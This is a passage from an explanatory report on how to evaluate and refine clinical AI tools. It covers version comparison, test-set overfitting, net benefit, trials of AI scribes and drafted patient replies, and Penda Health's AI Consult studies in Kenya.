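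The system might have memorized the corrected answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. For the other half, the share of correct values still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. The gain varied widely across the 31 kinds of question. F1 for dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, but for 20 kinds it changed by less than a point. On 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of a tumour's blood vessels, the system applied a rule it had learned for a similar kind of question, and F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%.

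The researchers in this experiment used reference answers in place of corrections from clinicians. Real corrections would probably have helped less, because busy doctors disagree with one another, skip questions and sometimes make mistakes, whereas reference answers are complete and consistent. The held-out questions were also of the same 31 kinds as the corrected ones, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of questions.

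### Better ways to compare versions

A fixed test set rules out changes in the patients, the users or who complains as causes of an improvement, because the developer tests every version on the same cases. It doesn't rule out a change of base model, so the developer also has to freeze the base model and make one change at a time. HACHI's developers made three changes in one round. If the supplier has withdrawn the old base model, the developer can run the old and new prompts on its replacement. If the effects of two changes may depend on each other, the developer needs four runs: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both.

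Test cases go out of date, so developers also need to compare versions on current patients. In silent running, the refined version processes the same visits as the live tool, but clinicians don't see its output. Differences in patients or dates therefore can't explain differences between the versions' results, and no patient is exposed to an untested version. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a chest X-ray tool in Britain's National Health Service that first ran silently, and Penda Health ran AI Consult silently in a control group. A review led by Adelaide University, described in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found that such trials vary enormously and lack clear guidelines.

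Silent running can show how accurate a version is and how many alerts it would send, but not whether care would improve, because nobody acts on the output. With documentation assistants, the signed note began as the live version's draft, so it shares that draft's wording and any errors the doctor missed. Scoring the live and silent versions against that note will therefore favour the live one. Developers should instead have independent raters check both drafts against the recording.

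Random assignment lets researchers compare versions of a tool in actual use, because the clinicians using each version should differ only by chance in their skill, enthusiasm and patients. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes how NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, randomly assigned patients' records to show an existing flu-vaccination alert or a revised one. The revised wording hardly changed how often alerts appeared, so the team removed the dismissal button and suppressed alerts in areas where staff carry out procedures. Alerts then fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and clinicians ordered no fewer vaccinations.

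A doctor who sees both versions of a tool may carry habits from one to the other, so it is often better to randomize doctors or whole practices, as NYU Langone did with its alerts about smoking. The main drawback is that the trial must be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 5% to 4% of notes, it would need about 6,700 notes in each group, and more if each doctor contributed many of them.

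Nercessian and colleagues propose a way to shrink trials of updated risk models. Patients flagged by both the old and new models should get the same care under either, so researchers can reuse those patients' data from the trial of the old model. They then mainly need to recruit patients whom only the new model flags. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut the number of new patients by 46.6%. The method works only if the patients, the treatment and the staff's willingness to follow the model are much the same as in the earlier trial.

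A hospital that plans to give everyone the new version can release it to its sites in stages, in random order. During the rollout, some sites have the new version and others don't, so researchers can separate its effect from a trend that affects all sites. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a trial of this type in Brazil, in which whole cities switch in stages from doctors reading X-rays alone to doctors reading them with AI.

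A staggered release without randomization provides weaker evidence. *Comparative effectiveness of ambient documentation tools in primary care* describes how Mass General Brigham, a US health system, replaced one documentation assistant with its next version practice by practice. Practices that switch early may be better organized or more enthusiastic about AI, which could make the new version look better than it is. Even weak evidence is uncommon, and the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor and adapt such tools in routine use.

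### Overfitting to a reused test set

A test set becomes less trustworthy as developers keep using it to choose between versions. They may overfit to it, making changes that help with its cases but not with others.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, identify three causes of false gains. A developer who tries eight prompts and keeps the highest scorer tends to pick one whose score was lucky. Repeated testing also produces flukes. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of passing at least one. And developers who know how earlier versions scored will shape the next one to suit the same cases. Using new cases every round would prevent only this last problem.

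Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team mostly from the FDA, simulated a developer who deliberately exploited a test set of 100 cases (*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, 2022). The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. With an ordinary significance test for each change, the developer got at least one worse version approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

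Most developers aren't trying to fool their own tests, and the damage is usually smaller. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest land, over 200 rounds with the same 2,000 test cases. Under common rules for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes weren't real improvements. But keeping the version that scored best still produced a true gain of 7.04 percentage points, which the test set overstated by only 0.43 points.

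In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate directly on the test set, which breaks a textbook rule. This inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons they highlight, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

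Choosing among 30 random settings carries little risk of overfitting, but the risk is much greater when an engineer reads a faulty note and writes an instruction to prevent that fault. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 held-out examples. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a milder case. A prompt chosen on 24 tasks raised the score on 500 tasks about other topics from 0.702 to 0.781, but this gain was smaller than the one on the original 24.

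Canvas Medical tested all seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same cases. Overfitting probably didn't inflate the scores much, because the median didn't rise while the team was changing prompts and structure. The risk of inflated scores is greater for later versions, because the company is making the cases and rubrics public and developers may train future base models on them.

Sun et al. and Feng et al. recommend similar remedies. Developers learn only whether a new version passed, without seeing scores or failed cases, and the pass mark accounts for the number of tests. Under these rules, Sun et al.'s system accepted no false improvements and still gained 7.02 points. But developers who learn only that a version was rejected don't know what to fix, so a company also needs a separate set of cases that its engineers can read freely.

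Held-out cases can also share an artefact with the development cases. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found gains that carried over to held-out problems only because both sets contained the same artefact. Hyperscribe's 736 real cases come from 168 patients, so a random split would put many patients on both sides. Splitting by patient would prevent this, and splitting by clinic would also test whether a fix works for doctors with other habits. New cases from new clinics are the best protection, but at $56 per rubric, two rubrics for each of 200 cases would cost about $22,000, roughly six times the computing cost of testing a version.

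## Measuring clinical utility

A new version of a tool may not benefit patients or staff even when careful testing shows that it is better at its task. Clinical utility is the benefit, net of harms and costs, that using a tool brings to patients, clinicians or a health service. People often infer it from the tool's accuracy, usability (how easily clinicians can do what they need with it) or adoption (how many clinicians use it).

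An accurate tool can be hard to use. Pictures like those from the X-ray reader in São Paulo can confuse staff even when the findings are right. A tool can also be easy to use but rarely used. Clinicians can start their replies to patients' messages from an AI draft, yet staff at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. Even a widely used tool can be useless. Every nurse on a ward might check a sepsis score because the hospital requires it, but the score won't change anyone's care if it flags only patients the nurses were already treating.

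### What adoption and satisfaction can establish

Expanse Navigator, from Google and the health-records company MEDITECH, searches and summarizes a patient's record, including scanned faxes. In January 2024, a 40-bed hospital in Wisconsin gave 176 staff access to it. Vardoulakis (2025), in *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings*, reports that 163 of them (93%) had opened it within three months. They had run just over 4,000 searches, an average of about 25 each, or two a week, which is low for people who look things up in records all day. Anyone who opened the tool even once counted as a user, so a few people may have done most of the searching.

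Of 72 staff who answered the survey, 62 were satisfied with the tool, and 63 of 69 said it felt faster than the old search. Among the 19 who answered the satisfaction question both before and after the launch, the number satisfied rose from two to 15. Such a large change is unlikely to be due to chance, though people who disliked the tool may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. Google paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

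The study can't establish that the tool saved time, because nobody timed a search. Before the launch, the researchers watched 21 staff at work and tested the tool with three users, who needed more explanation of how it organized information. This feedback probably improved the training. The study had no second hospital that received the tool without this preparation, so it can't establish that listening to users caused the high adoption, as the researchers believe it did.

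Low adoption would have been more informative, because an unused tool can't help anyone. The hospital could have measured utility by timing staff as they looked for the same facts with the old search and the new one. It could also have counted how often they found information such as an allergy recorded only in a fax, and how often finding it changed the treatment.

### Process and outcome measures

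In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging medical care by its structure, process and outcome. Structure means the staff, buildings and equipment. A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether they wrote down an appropriate diagnosis. An outcome measure records what happened to patients, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death.

Patients care about outcomes, but outcomes also depend on age, income, luck and other things a tool can't change. Process measures, which track what clinicians do, respond sooner, but they are only as good as the evidence that the process helps patients. Flu vaccine orders are therefore a better measure than note length.

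Measuring a tool's effect on outcomes also requires much larger studies than measuring its effect on treatment. Suppose a tool raises the share of patients who receive the right treatment from 60% to 70%, and the right treatment cuts the risk of hospital admission from 4% to 2%. The admission rate then falls only from 2.8% to 2.6%, because most patients would have received the right treatment anyway and few would have been admitted. A trial would need about 350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change in treatment, and about 103,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting the change in admissions. Any trial in primary care has this problem, including the trial of AI Consult in Kenya.

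### Net benefit

For tools that raise alerts, researchers can estimate utility before running a trial. Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in 2006, which puts the patients a tool finds and its false alarms on a single scale. The calculation starts from t, the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. If a doctor would order a test for patients with at least a 10% chance of a disease, but not for others, t is 10%.

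Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who is ill, and H the harm of acting on one who isn't. If a patient's risk is p, acting brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H. When p equals t, the doctor is indifferent, so the two are equal:

tB = (1 − t)H, and therefore H/B = t/(1 − t)

A doctor who acts at 10% thus treats a false alarm as one ninth as bad as a missed case. Compared with acting on nobody, a tool that produces TP true positives and FP false positives brings a total gain of TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by B and by the number of patients, n, gives

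net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients, 62 of whom are ill. The original version finds 60 of the ill patients and raises 180 false alarms. Staff complain, the developer revises the tool, and the new version finds 57 and raises 90 false alarms. The table adds a third policy, acting on every patient without any tool.

| | Original | Revised | Act on everyone |
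|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| False alarms | 180 | 90 | 938 |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | 0.040 | 0.047 | −0.042 |
| Net benefit at t = 2% | 0.0563 | 0.0552 | 0.0429 |

At a t of 10%, the original version scores 0.060 − 0.180 × 1/9, or 0.040, and the revision scores 0.057 − 0.090 × 1/9, or 0.047. This advantage is equivalent to finding seven more ill patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. At a t of 2%, a false alarm counts only 1/49 as much as a missed case, so the original does better, by the equivalent of finding about one more ill patient per 1,000.

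The revision misses three more patients and avoids 90 false alarms, so it is better only if a missed case is less than 30 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold probability t above about 3.2%. More accuracy data wouldn't settle which version to use, because the choice depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and the nurse who answers the alarms may judge that differently from the patient.

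The right t also depends on what acting on an alert involves. Net benefit is positive only if the share of correct alerts is higher than t. For Epic's sepsis model, that share was as low as 13% at one health system, at the settings Wong and colleagues examined. Those alerts could be worthwhile if they prompt a nurse to visit the bedside, but probably not if they prompt a course of strong antibiotics.

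The formula assumes that staff act on every alert, but complaints about false alarms give some reason to doubt this. If staff acted on all of the revised version's alerts but ignored a random 3% of the original's, the revised version would have the higher net benefit even at a t of 2%. Net benefit is therefore a forecast, and a hospital still has to check whether staff respond to the alerts and whether their response helps.

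### Trials of note-drafting assistants

Documentation assistants raise no alerts, so trials mostly measure the time clinicians spend on notes and how exhausted they feel. The journal *NEJM AI* published two randomized trials in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to its competitor Nabla or to no assistant.

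*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the other trial, from the University of Wisconsin's health system. All 66 participants received an assistant from Abridge. They were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The trial lasted 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the UCLA results.

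| | DAX Copilot (UCLA) | Nabla (UCLA) | Abridge (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much clinicians used it | 33.5% of visits | 29.5% of visits | 71% (median) |
| Change in time spent on notes | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −21 minutes a day |
| Change in exhaustion or burnout | −0.32 points out of 4 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 points out of 4 (−0.46 to +0.01) | 20% less burnout |

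In the UCLA trial, only Nabla saved a statistically significant amount of time. That isn't good evidence that Nabla is better than DAX Copilot, because the trial compared each product with no assistant and the two confidence intervals overlap a lot.

Low use probably explains part of the small effect. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, it cut their note-writing time in those visits by about a third. But they may have picked the visits where it helped most, so using it in every visit might not save a third. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the software and saw at least 20 patients a week, which may be why they used it so much more.

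Simulations can give more favorable results. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one, but the visits were not significantly shorter.

In the Wisconsin trial, clinicians initially appeared to work about 30 minutes less a day outside working hours. But converting usage data to a standard eight-hour day had produced some extreme values. Without the top 3% of observations, the saving fell to 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, and was no longer significant. The saving in time spent on notes was much more robust, at 0.34 hours (0.25 to 0.43) after a similar but smaller exclusion.

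A much larger, non-randomized study had a similar result. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 21% of whom had adopted an assistant. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and saw about one extra patient every two weeks, but their use of the record outside working hours did not change significantly.

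### Burnout, note quality and errors

The effects on burnout look larger than the time savings. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-institution study, said the time saved was unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. Assistants may also help by sparing doctors the effort of listening and typing at once. In interviews, the Wisconsin clinicians described less mental strain and more attention to the patient. If this explanation is right, an assistant can have clinical utility even when it saves no time.

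Alternatively, the surveys may overstate the benefit. Participants in both trials knew whether they had the assistant, and someone who has just received a tool they wanted may feel better for a while. Studies without a control group provide even weaker evidence. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but some of that drop might have happened without the scribe. In the Wisconsin trial, the fall in burnout lasted, which counts against brief enthusiasm as the explanation. The trial's other main measure, professional fulfilment, improved only slightly and not significantly.

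*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the evidence that AI assistants save documentation time as low-certainty. The range it calculates for the likely effect on burnout at a new site includes no effect.

Evidence on errors is thinner. The UCLA physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with averages of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and there was one mild adverse event. These reports leave out errors the physicians didn't notice. In Wisconsin, researchers used a language model to score 7,966 notes. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.97 for bringing information together. The accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.93, so some notes scored well below the average.

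Some of the benefits go to the health system. In a sample of 6,110 Wisconsin notes, the diagnosis codes matched the documentation better when the assistant had drafted the note (6.87 out of 10, against 5.94). The health system also cut the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35, which reduced its spending on scribes by $4.4 million, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

Much less is known about patients. Twenty of the 856 patients invited to interviews in Wisconsin took part, and they described more attentive clinicians and clearer notes. Patients who volunteer for an interview about AI may not be typical. Neither trial was designed to test whether patients became healthier, and UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* calls for longer studies of the quality, cost and experience of care.

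Both trials compared having an assistant with not having one, so they can't show whether refinements based on clinicians' feedback added any utility. The supplier of the Wisconsin assistant could also update it without notice during the trial, so Afshar and Baumann's team checked usage data every two weeks for sudden shifts.

### Drafted replies to patients

In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, a family doctor at Dartmouth Health said that patients' messages can reach about 500 a week and keep doctors like him working until 9:30 at night. Software that drafts the replies has so far saved little time.

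In a 2024 Stanford pilot described by Physician's Weekly, 162 clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. The time they spent reading and writing messages didn't change, but among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, the task load score fell from 61.31 to 47.26. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found, across 35 studies, that many clinicians felt less burdened but measured savings were inconsistent.

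At the New York health system, refining the prompt raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* analysed the activity logs of 75 staff there from October 2023 to August 2024. Patients received replies 6.76% sooner, although staff needed slightly more steps to send them. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had extra text to look at. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a prompt that suits one group may put off the other.

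In a 2026 study at Columbia University's medical center, clinicians replied 29.5% faster when they used an AI draft, but replies overall became 8.6% slower after the hospital introduced the tool, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. These results can both be true if clinicians use drafts mainly for easy messages. Suppose a doctor answers easy messages in two hours and hard ones in ten, with or without AI, and uses drafts only for the easy ones. Replies that began as drafts will look 80% faster than the others, even though the tool saved no time.

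The overall figure avoids this problem because it includes every message, but Overton (2026) notes in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* that the study was retrospective. Something else may have slowed replies in the same period. Turnaround also measures how long the patient waits, not how long the clinician works. After-hours work on messages didn't fall meaningfully, and it rose for messages that arrived outside clinic hours, though the researchers urge caution about the after-hours results.

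### Time spent editing drafts

Whether an AI draft saves work depends on how much of it the clinician has to change. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated this at Dartmouth without asking anyone to edit. Their software compares the draft with the reply a clinician wrote to the same message. It calculates how much of the clinician's reply the draft contains and how much of the draft the clinician would keep, then combines the two shares into a score from 0 to 1.

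The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. The method probably overstates the editing needed, because it counts every difference from the clinician's own reply as a needed edit, and few doctors would rewrite three quarters of a colleague's sensible answer. But comparing the replies still showed a real fault in the models. Without special instructions or training, they asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, compared with 36% for clinicians, and tended to offer an assessment instead. Training on preferences based on the themes of good replies raised the models' figure to 29%.

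The amount of text changed is also a poor measure of how long an edit takes. A doctor can delete a friendly paragraph in a second but may need several minutes to check one sentence about a blood test. The Dartmouth researchers plan to measure editing time next. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study of how long physicians' edits take. Editing messages that interpreted clinical information took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so common that they took the most time in total. A developer who wants to save doctors time should therefore probably start with scheduling, perhaps by giving the tool access to the appointment calendar.

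Fewer edits to AI drafts aren't always a good sign. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors that the researchers had planted. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe and 80% said the drafts reduced mental workload. Yet the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One of the errors was a misspelled drug name. A study that measured only speed and satisfaction would have counted sending that reply unedited in the tool's favour.

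## AI Consult in Kenya: from clinician feedback to a randomized trial

AI Consult has an unusually full public record, including clinicians' complaints, the changes Penda Health made in response, and a randomized trial that measured patient outcomes.

Penda is a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night and handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers often have no doctor to consult. Penda's standards were already fairly high before it used language models, which left less for an AI tool to improve. In 2019 and 2020 it built simple reminders into the health record for some common conditions, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%.

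### Version 1: advice on request

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a type of advice and received an answer from GPT-4o. Clinicians soon said the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added an option that limited them to a paragraph. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that this option accounted for 61% of requests over the next eight months, while use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 60% of visits, perhaps because use kept growing.

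Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs up. A panel of doctors was more critical when it later reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. The panel found 86% of the answers helpful but 7.8% potentially harmful, most often because they recommended an unsuitable medicine. Some errors occurred because the model lacked local context. It interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen level that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

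Penda's own audit of 100 early cases had found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of that size would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards of harm.

In 62% of the consultations, the clinician changed nothing in the notes after reading the advice. Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%), whereas the tool reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 cases (22%) in which the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the tool approving a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow such advice by doing nothing, which is a simpler explanation for the difference than a preference for bad advice.

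Clinicians also told Obong'o and colleagues that they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a tool that runs only on request, because a clinician who is confident but wrong won't ask for help.

### Version 2: green, yellow and red

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit without a request. When the clinician finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name. The prompt describes local diseases, Kenyan guidelines and Penda's procedures, and gives examples of what deserves each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

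- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can keep the original decision even after a red alert. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician had recorded only the tonsillitis, but added iron deficiency anaemia after the tool pointed out the result.

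Penda reached this design through many small refinements, some before the launch and some during the first month of use.

| Problem | How Penda found it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice arrived as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, after the clinician had explained the plan | Testing before launch | The software calls the model when the clinician leaves a field in the record |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Testing before launch | Acknowledging an alert no longer calls the model |
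| Too many red alerts concerned gaps in the patient's history | Testing with clinicians | A more lenient threshold for history, while missing vital signs still earn a red alert |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | Early testing | A green tick when there is no concern |
| Alerts asked for tests the clinics lacked, or for children's blood pressure, which Penda doesn't routinely take | Clinicians' feedback after launch | New instructions in the prompt |
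| Answers took too long | Watching clinicians at every clinic | Rewritten code that returns an answer in under three seconds on average |

None of these refinements changed the model's weights. The delays didn't show up in testing because they arose only when many clinicians used the tool at once. A thumbs down probably wouldn't have revealed them either, since a clinician could give one for late advice or for bad advice.

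Penda relaxed the threshold for alerts about patient history, even though the alerts were reasonable, because acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change too much about how they record it. Relaxing the threshold probably made the tool easier to work with, but the tool's standard for recording history is now lower than good practice might require.

In the first two weeks, about 13% of clinicians' ratings were thumbs down, and the weekly figure then settled between 4% and 7%. The refinements could explain this drop, but dissatisfied clinicians may also have stopped rating responses. Clinicians rated only 12.5% of responses over the whole period.

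### The "left in red" rate

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate to see whether clinicians acted on alerts. This is the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was red. For example, if a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, gets a red alert, and acknowledges it but keeps the prescription, the visit is left in red. If the clinician removes the antibiotic instead, the model checks again and will probably return green.

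Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, so it could calculate the rate for both groups. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both, so the alerts were changing very little. In March 2025 Penda began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly advice, and managers told clinicians their own rates and how they ranked among their peers. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to about 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

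Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid triggering alerts. The share of their visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. The exceptions were the clinicians with the highest "left in red" rates, who had slipped back by the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest.

Coaching doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Penda was also making the tool faster and more reliable at about the same time. The rate is also only a rough guide to the quality of care, since a clinician can clear an alert either by treating the patient differently or by adding a sentence to the notes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of those left in red for diagnosis and 20.5% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, they found errors in similar shares of red and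 green visits (29.4% and 30.7%). They also found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended green for treatment.

### The 2025 quality improvement study

Korom and colleagues studied the tool's effect during this rollout, which ran at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. They report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. The paper gives the larger group as 20,589 visits and OpenAI's summary gives it as 20,859, so somebody probably swapped two digits.

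A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know that the study was about an AI tool, or which clinicians had it. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

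| Type of error | First month | Main period, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The main results are the 16% fall in diagnostic errors and the 13% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits. Combined with the 13% fall, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Such high rates suggest that the physicians rated strictly, the notes left out a lot, or care was often poor.

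The physicians often disagreed about whether there was an error. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the category. Such noise tends to hide real differences, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the result.

A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, and those without it about 490. If a clinician asked about a child's vomiting but didn't write down the answer, the raters couldn't tell that the clinician had asked.

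Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When staff phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234). Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Whether patients seek care elsewhere may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who had received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), possibly because they had got the medicine they wanted.

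Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. One report concerned an infant with fever and low oxygen who died in the study's first month, after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts didn't always appear on the screen at that stage.

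OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the raters, took part in the analysis and advised on the tool's development. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, but the company still had an interest in the result. Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the notes. Its ratings showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may have rated the notes more favourably because clinicians had revised them in response to another OpenAI model, which may judge notes in a similar way.

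### The 2026 randomized trial

A trial designed to measure patients' outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

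The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool.

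Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

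### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is 1.08, which slightly favours the control group. The adjusted and unadjusted ratios can differ because the groups had different mixes of clinics. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at each of two clinics, but clinic A has sicker patients.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
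|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4%) | 33 of 1,100 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both | 27 of 1,500 (1.8%) | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the patients treated with it came from clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

The real trial had a similar imbalance because the researchers randomized clinical officers rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The statistical model accounts for differences in underlying failure rates between clinics and between officers when estimating the tool's effect. This also keeps one officer with many failures from dominating the result.

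This is a sound way to analyse such a trial, and the adjusted figure is probably the better estimate. But it depends on a model fitted to only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The model's estimates favour the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is less impressive than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure comes from the adjusted odds, and the AI group had eight more failures.

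### Too few failures to see a modest benefit

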